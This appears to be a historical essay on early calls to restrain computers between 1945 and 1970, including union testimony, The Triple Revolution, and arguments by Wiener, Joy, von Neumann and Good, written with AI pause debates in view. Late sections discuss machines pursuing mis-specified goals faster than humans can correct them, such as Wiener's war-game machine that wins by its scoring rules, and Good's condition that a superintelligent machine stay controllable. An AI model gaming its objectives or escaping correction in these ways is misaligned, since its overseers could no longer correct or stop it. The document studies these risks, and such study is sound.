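# Would restricting computers have worked? Early calls for restraint, the record of other technologies, and what they imply for AI

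## Computers from 1945 to 1970, and what it means to restrict a technology

An electronic digital computer carries out long sequences of arithmetic and logical steps by switching electrical pulses, and people can give it a new task by changing its instructions. Engineers in the United States and Britain built the first ones during and just after the Second World War. In 1950 the United States had a handful, most of them used by the armed forces or government laboratories. By 1970 it had tens of thousands, and its banks, airlines and tax offices relied on them.

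Between 1945 and 1970, some scientists, trade unionists and campaigners wanted governments or employers to slow the spread of computers, license them or steer their use. Nobody stopped the computer. Whether anybody could have, and whether people would have been better off, matters in 2026 because researchers, company heads and politicians are arguing over proposals to control the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) development. Early computing is a useful case for them because enough time has passed to check which fears came true.

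### From a handful of machines to tens of thousands

The US Army unveiled ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania in February 1946. It weighed 30 tons and ran on 18,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves that switched its currents, according to Ghosts of DC's *The Electronic Brain on Connecticut Avenue*, a local history based on newspaper reports of the time. Its operators had to rewire it for every new problem, as Ben Seligman recalled in Commentary magazine in the mid-1960s. Later machines kept their instructions in electronic memory alongside the data, so a new job needed only a new program. These machines are called stored-program computers, and they are what most people have meant by "computer" ever since.

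Kenneth Flamm, in *Military Roots*, a chapter of his history *Creating the Computer*, dates the regular operation of the first American computer that met the strict definition to the spring of 1950. This computer, SEAC, was the country's only one that spring. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, built it in two years for an estimated $188,000. The Air Force paid for it as a stopgap because larger computer projects kept falling behind schedule, and used it to work on budgets and supply plans. The other main uses of computing machinery in those years were also military: artillery tables, code-breaking, and aircraft and missile design.

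The Office of Naval Research's *A Survey of Automatic Digital Computers* (1953) describes nearly one hundred American and foreign designs, based on questionnaires that their builders answered that February. Several were unfinished. AVIDAC, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, filled 500 square feet. In March 1953 it was solving problems with a quarter of its intended memory while engineers were still debugging it.

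Civilian use began with the UNIVAC, which the Census Bureau accepted in March 1951. The Bureau used it for part of the 1950 population census and all of the 1954 economic census, according to the Bureau's *UNIVAC I*. By the autumn of 1954, twelve UNIVACs were operating across the country, seven of them in government bureaus or the armed services, according to a New York Times report that Ghosts of DC cites. IBM, which dominated the market for punched-card office machines, at first saw no commercial market for computers. It built its first computer, the 701, for government customers during the Korean War. By 1954 it had made nineteen, which it rented for $20,000 a month each, compared with around $300 for its other machines.

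Cheaper models greatly increased the number of computers. IBM announced the 650 in 1953 and sold more than a thousand. It eventually shipped more than twelve thousand of the small 1401. By the late 1950s, transistors, which are smaller and more reliable switches, were replacing vacuum tubes, according to the Computer History Museum's *The First Mainframes*. Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) put the number of general-purpose computers from American manufacturers at about 7,300 at the end of 1961, roughly half of them with transistors. In 1960 the total was probably nearer four or five thousand, since most of the tube machines on the list were older models and IBM delivered the first 1401 only that September.

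By then the typical computer did office work. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories listed payroll, stock control, insurance premiums, bank accounting and reservations among the commercial applications in its survey of American machines. Punched-card machines called tabulators had done much of this work since the 1890s. *Chromium Plated Tabulator* (2001), an article on the history of business computing, opens with a 1967 remark that many organizations saw data processing as "the old tabulating operation with chromium plating".

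Counts of computers from this period need care because people disagreed about what to include. *1955 computer survey in US* (Ciardiello, 2009) summarizes a magazine report that nearly 2,800 digital computers had been installed by June 1955, which is far too many unless it includes small punched-card calculators. The trade census for 1961 listed about 7,100 of these calculators separately. A year later, Computers and Automation counted 12,882 general-purpose machines, including about 1,300 of types that the 1961 census had classed as calculators. Seligman wrote in Commentary that 20,000 computers were in use in the United States by 1963. The gap between the last two totals is about what one would expect if Seligman's source also counted the calculators.

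These sources allow only a rough estimate of the number of computers in 1970. History of Information's *35,000 Computers Are Operational in the United States* gives a figure of 35,000 for 1967. *Computers in the Federal Government* (Gray, 1979) reports over 325,000 at the end of 1977, after six years of growth at more than 25 percent a year. Projecting forward from the 1967 figure at 25 percent a year gives about 68,000 for 1970, and projecting back from the 1977 figure gives the same, though the data are too rough for such close agreement to mean much. Some totals for the early 1970s are more than twice as high, so "tens of thousands, perhaps more" is safer than any single number.

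Everyday dependence on computers is easier to establish. In 1951 no bank or airline owned a UNIVAC. In 1971 Time reported that computers tracked almost every bank check in the United States, reserved nearly all seats on scheduled airlines and reviewed every federal income tax return.

### Automation and cybernation

People who worried about computers in the 1950s and 1960s usually worried about automation in general, meaning machines that do and control work that people did before. An automatic lathe, for example, measures each part as it makes it, resets its cutting tools to allow for wear, and replaces them when they are blunt. It uses feedback, the correction of an action by its own results, and does not need a general-purpose computer.

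The social scientist Donald Michael (1962) invented the word "cybernation" to cover both automation and computers, partly to avoid writing out both terms every time. *Cybernation*, his pamphlet for a California research center, described a range from machines that make objects to machines that analyze data, with mixed systems such as a computer-controlled oil refinery in between. The word comes from "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener was also among the first to warn about what such machines might do to employment.

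Other writers soon used "cybernation" more narrowly. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, kept "automation" for self-correcting machines and used "cybernation" for connecting those machines to computers, which let them respond to a far wider range of events. This sense is more useful because it separates the automation that depended on computers from the rest. Automation and computers can still be treated as one subject because, as the critic Paul Mattick (1962) wrote in discussing Michael's pamphlet, they "usually go together" in industry. They also raised the same fear of job loss, whether a 1401 replaced a bookkeeper or an automatic lathe replaced a machinist.

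A restriction on computers would not have covered other factory machines, such as the lathe. Even then, people disagreed about how much of the factory it would have affected. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in the 1960s cited a study of thirty-six industries, covering almost half of civilian employment, in which only fourteen could possibly use computers to control production. Eight of the fourteen were industries like petroleum refining and electric power, which were already heavily mechanized. If that is right, much of what people feared from "the computer" in factories would have happened even under a complete ban on computers, and the case for a restriction was stronger in offices.

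### Forms of restraint

Restraint here means any deliberate choice to build or use less of a technology than was possible, or to build or use it later. Such measures differ considerably in strength, and people who argue about "stopping" a technology often have different ones in mind.

A ban forbids an activity indefinitely. A ban on computers would have meant a law against making or selling them, which the United States never passed. A moratorium, or pause, halts a stated activity and is meant to be temporary. Michael raised this possibility in his 1962 pamphlet, in a section headed "A Moratorium on Cybernation?"

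Licensing allows an activity but requires people to get official permission first. The nearest thing to licensing in American computing was a study that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, began in the 1960s. *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (Selwyn, 1970) examined the related question of whether large computer installations were so much cheaper per calculation than small ones that computing might become a public utility, like electricity. If the Commission had come to treat computing services as it treated telephone service, firms might have needed its approval to sell them.

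Pacing limits how fast a technology advances or spreads without halting it, and it can be a side effect of other measures. If an employer must retrain or compensate every worker whom a machine displaces, machines cost more and arrive more slowly. The President's Council of Economic Advisers, which Seligman quotes with some disgust in Commentary, objected that such schemes could not protect workers completely "without unduly slowing the pace of technical advance". A supporter of pacing would have wanted that slowdown.

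Governments can also restrict a technology by ending their funding for it. In 1953 the National Bureau of Standards, which had built the SEAC computer, got into a political fight over a battery additive that its tests had found worthless. The new Eisenhower administration ordered a review of the Bureau, and the reviewers advised removing all work that the Defense Department funded. Military money had supported most of the computer program. Flamm reports in *Military Roots* that the Bureau's budget roughly halved, its staff fell from 4,600 to 2,800, and its computer work never recovered. Fear of computers didn't motivate the cuts, but they show how quickly a government can withdraw from a field it funds.

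The mildest way to restrict a technology is to limit one use of it. Time reported in the 1960s that the Los Angeles police planned to keep details of crimes and known criminals on computers. A city council could have banned those files and still let the police department run its payroll on the same machine.

Each of these can fall on research or on deployment. The cuts of 1953 fell on research. They ended laboratory work but left every customer free to buy a computer from someone else. A cap on the number of 1401s in offices would have restricted deployment, while IBM's engineers could have gone on designing. The two are never fully separate, because sales pay for research and companies decide what to build based on what they expect to sell. IBM decided to produce the 650 in large part because its own Washington office promised to sell fifty of them to government users. A rule against federal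 purchases might therefore have stopped a product at the design stage.

### When a restriction works and when it helps

Any of these measures can be tested for whether it was feasible and whether it was beneficial. A restriction is feasible if it would have slowed the technology for long enough to be useful. How long that is depends on what people meant to do with the time, since a year is enough to hold hearings but not to retrain a workforce. A restriction is beneficial if the harm it avoids is greater than the benefit it gives up plus the burden of enforcing it. A restriction can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a government might succeed in delaying a technology that it should have welcomed.

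Both tests require comparing what happened with a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened otherwise. The cuts at the Bureau of Standards, for example, may have held back American computing even though it boomed in the years after 1953. The Bureau had built the first magnetic disk drive, which inspired IBM's later commercial one, and might have produced more such inventions if its funding had not been cut.

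A counterfactual is more believable if it begins with a change that somebody at the time had the power, and some reason, to make. President Eisenhower could have stopped federal agencies from renting computers, for example, but nobody could have erased physicists' knowledge of the vacuum tube. A believable counterfactual also includes other people's reactions. Buyers look for another supplier, and engineers who lose one job take another, so a restriction nearly always achieves less than its text suggests.

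It must also account for what people would have done without the technology, since they would seldom have done nothing. When the Bureau dedicated SEAC in June 1950, the Air Force's comptroller, Edwin Rawlings, explained that punched-card equipment had already cut certain planning calculations from years to a few months, and that the new machine should cut them to days. Ghosts of DC quotes the remarks from the New York Times. Without SEAC, the Air Force could still have made its plans, but the calculations would have taken a few months instead of the expected days. That is a much smaller loss than having no means of calculation at all.

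Finally, a counterfactual is most reliable about the period soon after the change. Suppose Washington had halted all deliveries of IBM's 1401 for the whole of 1962. Computers and Automation reported 1,750 delivered by the end of 1961 and 3,850 installed by December 1962, so the halt would have kept about 2,100 machines out of customers' offices, minus any they rented from other makers instead. That modest claim is fairly firm, but a claim about 1965 would be much weaker. IBM had 5,200 more 1401s on order at the start of 1962, and if its factories had kept working through the halt, most of the missing computers could have arrived within months of its end.

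## What critics of computers asked for, 1947 to 1970

The best-known critics of computers asked for much less than a one-year halt to new IBM 1401s. Most of them wanted employers or the government to look after workers who lost their jobs to machines. One group wanted the government to license cybernation, but also wanted more of it. Norbert Wiener came closest to calling for a halt in an offer he made to a union leader in 1949, but that offer was only one of the courses he suggested.

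### Wiener's two letters

Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had done military research during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles for an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused in a letter, which the Atlantic Monthly published as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

Norbert Wiener objected to guided missiles and did not mention computers or jobs. He wrote that the missiles' only practical use was "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki no scientist could assume that sharing information was innocent. He did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

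Wiener knew that his refusal would not delay the missile. The scientist could ask the government for the paper, which it owned, so Wiener described his protest as "pro forma". He hoped that other scientists would read the letter and decide for themselves what to share. He did not want military agencies to decide, because he thought that continuing wartime secrecy in peacetime would end in "the death of science". He was limiting one use of his own work, and he did not ask for a law to enforce that limit.

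By 1949 Wiener was worried about factories too. A large industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making servo-mechanisms, devices that control a machine by feedback. He turned the company down "unconditionally" and wrote on August 13 to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW). Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, said he could have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells. The computer would turn shafts that drove the machinery, and sensors would send the shafts' positions back to it.

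Such a computer would suit many kinds of plant, and manufacturers could mass-produce it. Wiener thought it would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and gave an automatic car assembly line as an example. He guessed that unemployment would become critical in ten to twenty years, or perhaps in only two if a war forced companies to replace drafted workers quickly.

Wiener thought that refusing one company was not enough, since others would soon suggest the same method to it. He told Reuther that he would support either of two policies loyally and without pay. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines itself and putting the profits into an organization that served labor. Or, if Reuther thought "complete suppression" of the ideas was the right course, Wiener would back that. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would look for a company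 with a liberal and honest labor policy and give it his ideas. He admitted that he knew of no company both honest enough to trust with them and strong enough to keep control of them.

One of the founders of the field offered to help suppress automatic factories at a time when the United States had no stored-program computer in regular operation. His offer doesn't show that he wanted suppression. He left the choice to Reuther, and he wrote more favorably about having the union make the machines, which he said would not be "at all foolish."

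He also did not say how a union could suppress an idea. The UAW might have refused to work beside such machines in the car plants where it had members, but it had no say over university laboratories or the armed forces, and Wiener warned that the ideas were "very much in the air". His offer covered computers that run factories, and he did not discuss the office machines that became far more common. Later, in 1960, he made the more general argument that machines might act too fast for people to correct them.

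### What the unions asked of Congress

Reuther did not publicly ask for either of Wiener's policies. By 1955 he was also president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of industrial unions. The CIO held a conference on automation in Washington that April. Union officials wanted Congress to investigate the subject, and a subcommittee held nine days of hearings in October.

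Time's *Automation*, a news report on Reuther's testimony, describes him as "full of foreboding". He told the subcommittee that 41 workers on an automatic production line for engine blocks did what had once taken 117, and predicted that electronic controls would eventually run entire plants and offices. He wanted the Eisenhower administration to start planning for automation at once. Otherwise, he warned, the country would drift into mass unemployment and a "catastrophic depression".

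Reuther was more specific in a speech the following June. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1956) reported that he wanted a permanent committee of government, company and union representatives to study the effects of automation. When its contracts with the car makers ran out in 1958, his union would also seek a shorter working week, more pay during layoffs and higher pensions. The committee would only have carried out studies and the other demands were for compensation, so none of them would have stopped a company from installing a machine. Reuther also said in the speech that automation could soon raise living standards.

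Reuther's opponents sometimes argued against a more extreme demand than the one he made. The day after Reuther testified, Benjamin Fairless, chairman of US Steel, said in a speech that fears about automation were "just plain silly", and pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950 even as dial telephones spread. He then asked his audience to imagine that technical progress in the car industry had stopped in 1908. Time quotes him as saying that a 1955 car made with the tools of 1908 would cost well over $65,000. That is a good argument against freezing technology, which Reuther had not proposed. Replies like this may have helped create the impression that unions wanted to stop the machines.

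Howard Coughlin, whose union represented office workers, spoke more directly about computers than any other witness. He told the subcommittee on October 18 that most experts expected electronic machines to displace people fastest in offices. The Office Employes International Union (1955) put his testimony on the front page of its newspaper. One of his examples was a 25-ton machine at a West Coast bank that did the bookkeeping for 50,000 checking accounts every day. The bank had claimed that it would not reduce its staff, but Coughlin did not believe it could find other work for everyone.

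Coughlin wanted employers to train displaced clerks for the new jobs that came with the machines. If there was no such job, a clerk who had been promoted should have the right to "bump back" to a lower position, depending on seniority and qualifications. Anyone who had to leave should get generous severance pay, and workers who stayed should share in the gains from higher productivity. His union was already writing some of these protections into its contracts, but he pointed out that non-union offices had none. He expected serious problems but told the subcommittee, "I do not subscribe to the view that dire things lie ahead." His members had as direct an interest as anyone in keeping computers out of offices, but he asked only that employers protect them when the computers came.

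George Meany, who led the federation that the CIO and the American Federation of Labor formed that December, took a similar position. He insisted that labor would not resist industrial progress, according to *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, a newspaper article from March 1956. He wanted unions to greatly expand their training programs so members could learn the latest mechanical and electronic methods, and he warned them to protect the working conditions they had already won.

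The subcommittee sent its conclusions to its parent committee on November 25, 1955. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) names 27 witnesses, including six union officials. Subcommittee members found it "highly gratifying" that no witness had opposed automation. They saw no need for broad new legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to promoting employment. They mainly recommended keeping the economy prosperous, so that people who lost one job could find another.

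The subcommittee did want employers to bear the costs of displacing and retraining workers, as a charge against the savings from automation. In its view, technological change that could not "pay its own way" in this sense was not progress. It also asked companies to consider business conditions and the need for jobs when timing their investments. That was a request for pacing, since a company that followed it would sometimes have put off buying a machine during a slump. But it was voluntary, and the subcommittee proposed no penalty for ignoring it.

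A shortage of scientists, engineers and skilled workers disturbed members most. They had heard that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States, and technicians at thirty or forty times the American rate. Politicians worried about falling behind were unlikely to slow their own country down on purpose.

The claim that everyone agreed may be overstated. The subcommittee's members wrote that they had passed over some differences of emphasis to present as much agreement as possible. They did not hear from Wiener, and they covered military uses only indirectly. Still, the account of Coughlin's testimony in his union's newspaper matches the subcommittee's description of labor's position, and the union had no reason to make its president sound milder than he was.

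In June 1956 the British member of parliament Ellis Smith asked the Prime Minister for an investigation on the American model, according to UK Parliament records. He also wanted ministers to meet experts and prepare a policy that would "minimise the friction" of automation. Like the American unions, he assumed that automation was coming.

### Licensing in *The Triple Revolution*

The 1955 hearings took place during an economic boom. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report acknowledged that this made it easier for workers to adjust, and warned that a recession could greatly magnify their problems. By the early 1960s unemployment was higher, and some critics no longer believed that retraining and severance pay would be enough.

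In March 1964, twenty-six people sent President Lyndon Johnson *The Triple Revolution* (Agger, Armstrong and colleagues, 1964), a memorandum about three changes that they thought were transforming the country: cybernation, nuclear weapons and the civil rights movement. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and Ben Seligman and Michael Harrington, who both wrote about automation. In a covering letter, they warned Johnson that the country faced "unprecedented economic and social disorder" unless it adopted policies like theirs.

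The signers, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), wrote that most Americans could buy goods only because they had jobs. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor. As machines took over the work, more people would lose the income they needed to buy what the machines made, and the country would have poverty and unused factories at the same time.

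The committee believed this had already begun. Output per hour of work grew by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, while official unemployment stayed at 5.5 percent or higher. The committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number. Some machines cost as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker they replaced. The committee proposed giving every individual and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

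The licensing proposal is the last of nine measures for the transition to this new economy. The others include public works, cheap housing, 100,000 additional teachers a year and a larger role for unions. To reduce hardship, the committee wanted the government to control "the speed and direction of cybernation" through licenses.

The committee called for the "encouragement and planned expansion of cybernation" and wanted public planning agencies to recommend ways to stimulate it, although the passage above sounds like a plan to hold computers back when read alone. Earlier in the same memorandum, the committee had disagreed with "some authorities" who wanted to slow technological change "so as to allow the industrial productive system time to adapt".

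The two sides wanted time for different purposes, which makes these passages easier to reconcile. The authorities hoped that an economy based on jobs could adjust if it had a few more years. The committee thought this economy was no longer viable, so there was no point in giving it more time. Licenses were meant to protect people while the country replaced it. They would also have let officials influence the direction of cybernation by approving some uses quickly and holding back others.

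The rest of the sentence about licensing supports this reading. In it, the committee proposed using minimum wages and taxes as incentives to move "as rapidly as possible" toward its goals. A higher minimum wage gives employers a reason to replace workers with machines, so it would have had the opposite effect from strict licensing. The committee seems to have wanted public planners to be able to speed up automation as well as slow it down. It also wanted those planners to study the effects of cybernation at different rates of innovation, which makes sense only if the government could influence the rate.

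The committee opposed a general slowdown, but it must have accepted some slowing in particular industries, because a license reduces hardship by controlling speed only if officials sometimes delay a machine that an employer wants to install. The committee did not explain who would need a license, which agency would issue it, or when the agency could refuse. A license to manufacture computers would have affected a handful of companies, whereas a license to install them would have involved thousands of offices and factories. The memorandum's signers said that they had not worked out their suggestions in full.

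Two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, disagreed with this part. They thought the measures for the transition suited the old economy of scarcity better than the move to one of abundance. The proposal was a real request for licensing, but it was vague and a minor part of a program whose main demand was a guaranteed income.

The committee did not name the authorities it disagreed with, although the quotation marks suggest that it had a particular text in mind. It may have meant Donald Michael, whose 1962 pamphlet had raised the question of a moratorium. The pamphlet's publisher and the committee were both in Santa Barbara, California. But nothing in the memorandum connects the quoted words with him, and they could just as easily have come from an economist or a government official. The unnamed authorities seem to have wanted a general slowdown, which is more than the unions had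 asked for and more than the committee would accept.

Lee White, one of Johnson's lawyers, replied for the White House on April 6 in a letter that Agger and colleagues printed alongside their own. He pointed to the administration's campaign against poverty and its request for a commission on technological change. He promised that officials would give the memorandum "thoughtful consideration" but did not mention licensing.

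### A commission to study automation

For several years before Johnson proposed his commission, politicians had described automation as a serious problem while insisting that the country needed it. Kennedy (1962) welcomed a report from an advisory committee on labor-management relations in *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*, and called the problem "as important as any we face". He said that the country must take every opportunity for technological development, but that it could not disregard "the human values involved".

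Senators of both parties wanted a body to study only automation. In July 1963 Jacob Javits and eight colleagues introduced a resolution for a presidential commission whose members would include five from business and five from unions. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing on July 6, 1964, reprints the resolution. The resolution begins by finding that technological change is "essential to the advancement of national prosperity and power", and then describes the readjustment of displaced workers as a major national problem.

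The commission would have predicted the main technological changes of the next ten years and their effects on employment, and recommended ways to share the costs. The resolution mentions retraining, relocation, early retirement and income for people between jobs. It also requires any sharing of costs to "assure the continued advance of the Nation's technology". That requirement would have made it hard for the commission to recommend a general slowdown, though it could still have recommended a licensing system.

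A rival bill from Philip Hart, Hubert Humphrey and Joseph Clark was even further from a call for restraint. It proposed a commission to promote the use of new technology, including the results of federal research, for needs that communities had not been able to meet. Its sponsors thought the country was using too little of what its laboratories had produced. Clark, who chaired the hearing, also hoped a commission would consider how disarmament might affect employment.

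By that July the subcommittee had heard about 26 witnesses on these and similar proposals. The July hearing was for the secretaries of commerce and labor, and Clark wanted their help combining the bills into one. The printed record also includes a statement from Seligman, who ran the research department of a shop workers' union and had signed *The Triple Revolution* a few months earlier. Some of the people who asked for licensing also asked for a study. Congress set up a commission, which reported in 1966.

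### How many people wanted a halt

None of these people demanded a halt to computers. Wiener came closest when he offered to support "complete suppression" of the automatic factory if Reuther chose it. Michael raised the question of a moratorium. The unnamed authorities wanted a slowdown, but they are known only from a fragment that their opponents quoted.

These are only some of the most prominent documents of the period, and somebody may well have called for a ban in a local newspaper or at a union meeting. But a movement to ban computers would probably have shown up in the programs of the unions whose members were at risk, in congressional hearings on automation, or in a manifesto by some of the most radical critics of the day. It appears in none of them, so on this evidence the popular picture of such a movement is wrong.

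Some people fought for narrower limits. Typesetters restricted computers through their contracts, and others opposed a National Data Center that would have pooled federal records. But the larger unions mostly wanted a share of the money automation would make, which they could get only if employers automated.

What the critics asked for affects which counterfactuals are believable. A ban on computers would have needed supporters with some power, and neither the unions nor the senators who worried most about automation wanted one. Licensing had twenty-six advocates, at least two of whom had doubts about the set of measures that included it. The most widely supported measure, making employers pay for retraining and severance, might have slowed the spread of computers a little, but neither Coughlin nor the subcommittee asked for it with that aim.

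## The arguments for restraint and the arguments against

Unions and senators mainly debated how to support people who lost their jobs to machines. A novelist and several scientists debated whether to restrain machines at all, and most of them were concerned with more than computers. Each of their arguments depends on a factual claim that we can now compare with later events.

### Butler's machines

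In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the English writer Samuel Butler described a country whose people had destroyed most of their machines after a professor persuaded them that machines would eventually supplant humanity. The professor admitted that the machines of his day were harmless. But machines had changed enormously in a few centuries while animals and plants had hardly changed, and he saw no reason why machines should stop improving. People also depended on them more and more. He warned that suddenly losing steam power would cause a general breakdown, because the population had grown to a size that only steam could support. He therefore wanted people to stop machines from improving while they still could, and to destroy the most advanced ones already in use.

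The Erewhonians got rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after a long quarrel over a type of mangle, a laundry machine, which they finally ruled dangerous.

Butler should not be counted as a supporter of a ban, because he also wrote a reply. In it, a second Erewhonian treats machines as extra limbs, so a better machine makes a person more capable and is not a rival. In a later preface, Butler traced this passage to an article he had published soon after his first one on machines, and added that this view had led him to a theory he believed to be "quite sound".

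The professor's argument depends on whether machines come to need people less as they improve. Computers improved quickly after 1950, but in 1970 they still needed people to design, program, power and repair them. The professor was thinking about millions of years, so this does not refute him, but his argument is a poor guide to when to act, since he could have made it just as well in 1770 or 1970.

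### Wiener on speed

Norbert Wiener made a more precise argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His main evidence was IBM's checkers program, which used records of past games to adjust how much weight it gave each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

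Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but this could happen long after the machine had finished its task. People control things by feedback, as a driver does when he brakes for a wall, and if he sees the wall too late he will hit it even if his brakes work. Wiener concluded that people had "better be quite sure" that a machine's purpose is the one they really want before they start it, if it will act too fast for them to interfere and they cannot undo its actions.

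He gave two examples of machines given the wrong purpose. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine learns from war games, because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the scoring rules of the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and sacrifice the country.

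Wiener wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance, but he did not ask for a halt. If people cannot speed up their understanding, they can follow that advice only by slowing improvements in performance, though he did not say so explicitly. He did say that scientists could not always justify "the naive assumption" that rushing to use new powers is best.

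Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a rebuttal in Science that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, because even a program that learns is applying rules that a person gave it, and any goals it seems to have are that person's. This is a good answer to Butler's professor, but it misses Wiener's main point, because the bottle factory ruins its owner by following his instructions.

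The weak point in Wiener's argument is the claim that serious harm will happen before people notice and react, which was false for most computers in 1960. If an office machine printed the wrong wages on Friday, a clerk could correct them on Monday. The claim was much closer to the truth for missile warning and air defense, where officers might have only minutes to decide. His argument therefore supports keeping computers out of fast and irreversible decisions, but gives little reason to limit the number of office computers.

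### Time for institutions to adapt

The unnamed authorities whom *The Triple Revolution* criticized wanted a slowdown because legislatures, schools and unions take years to change, while a profitable machine can spread faster than that. In the meantime, people suffer harms that better rules would have prevented. Slowing the machine down gives the rules time to catch up, whether or not the machine is clever or out of control. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) mention this benefit alongside the one they study formally, the chance to learn about a technology before expanding it.

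*The Triple Revolution* replied that an economy based on jobs could not be saved. That looked wrong once American unemployment fell below 4 percent in the late 1960s, though spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the fall.

A better reply is that institutions may not use the time. Congress held its hearings on automation in 1955 and did not pay for a large retraining program until 1962, after unemployment had risen. The seven-year gap supports the claim that institutions are slow, but the timing also suggests that Congress was responding to visible harm rather than preparing for harm it expected. If so, a pause that postponed the harm might also have postponed the response. The argument for delay is strongest when officials already know what to do but cannot do it quickly, as when a government must train thousands of teachers.

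### Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made a stronger demand in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but he thought small groups might be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He also thought no defensive shield would work. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), quotes Joy's conclusion that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", meaning limits on the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Joy pointed to arms control as a precedent.

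Joy asked people to give up some research, whereas the unions of the 1950s had accepted the machines themselves. If a small group can do great harm with knowledge alone, as Joy assumed, giving up the research is more urgent but also harder to carry out, because inspectors will struggle to find every group that is still working. Maas considers Joy's account of the risks partly outdated but thinks his question is still important and neglected.

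Joy's argument depends on the factual claim that defenses will fail. If vaccines, filters or other protections can keep up with the dangers, giving up the research does more harm than good, and may even prevent people from developing those protections. Computers in 1950 were nearly the opposite of what Joy feared. They were huge, could not copy themselves, and took large budgets to build. Joy's argument would have given governments little reason to look for them, even though they would have been easy to find.

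### Von Neumann's case against prohibition

The mathematician John von Neumann helped develop the stored-program computer, and one of his machines did calculations for the hydrogen bomb. In his Fortune magazine essay *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that technology was becoming too powerful for a world divided into separate nations.

He agreed with supporters of restraint about much of the danger. He thought habits and reaction times fix the pace of most human activities, and attributed the crisis partly to the speed of progress. He grouped automation with cheap nuclear energy, better communications and control of the climate as useful developments that could also be used to destroy. Yet he dismissed banning any particular technology as a "pseudosolution".

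Von Neumann argued that the sciences are so intertwined that in the long run people could hold back one technology only by ending all technological progress. He also thought useful and harmful techniques were too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He pointed out that governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science and had succeeded for perhaps half a decade. He guessed that a division between useful and harmful subjects would disappear within a decade.

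Harmful techniques can have military value, so anyone who broke a ban would gain an advantage over those who obeyed it. A ban would therefore have to cover the whole world. Von Neumann thought the existence of an authority able to enforce such a ban would be a sign that nations had already resolved their conflicts. He considered the most important obstacle cultural. Prohibiting invention went against "the whole ethos of the industrial age", and he expected people to accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

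He would have preferred to eliminate war, but he doubted that people's revulsion against it would last. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Von Neumann's central factual claim is that nobody can keep useful and harmful techniques apart for more than about ten years. Computers fit this claim unusually well, because the same machine could tabulate the census or calculate the path of a shell, depending only on its program. No rule about how to build computers could have allowed the first job and prevented the second. A rule about how people used them might have worked better, because a city could inspect its police department's files without understanding the circuits. Von Neumann was arguing against bans on invention and development, and the small, correct decisions he called for could have included limits on use.

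His own estimates also allow for a temporary measure. He wanted any separation of useful from harmful technology to be permanent, but acknowledged that gaining even a few years could matter in military secrecy. If a restriction is meant to provide time to train teachers or write a law, five or ten years may be enough. His essay is therefore a good argument against banning computers permanently, but a much weaker one against pausing or pacing their development.

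Von Neumann also warned that most early guesses about the social effects of technology are wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance. His own essay contains an example. He expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades, because he thought scientists were close to being able to predict the results. A government that used the best forecasts of 1955 to decide what to restrict might therefore have started with weather control. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the essay, comments that scientists are still "not even close" to making such predictions.

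### Good's case for building quickly

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes, thought delay could be deadly. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt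 from his book on AI, notes that people who quote this passage usually leave out both that condition and the opening sentence about survival. Barrat believes that Good had in mind problems such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and that Good thought only better thinking could solve them.

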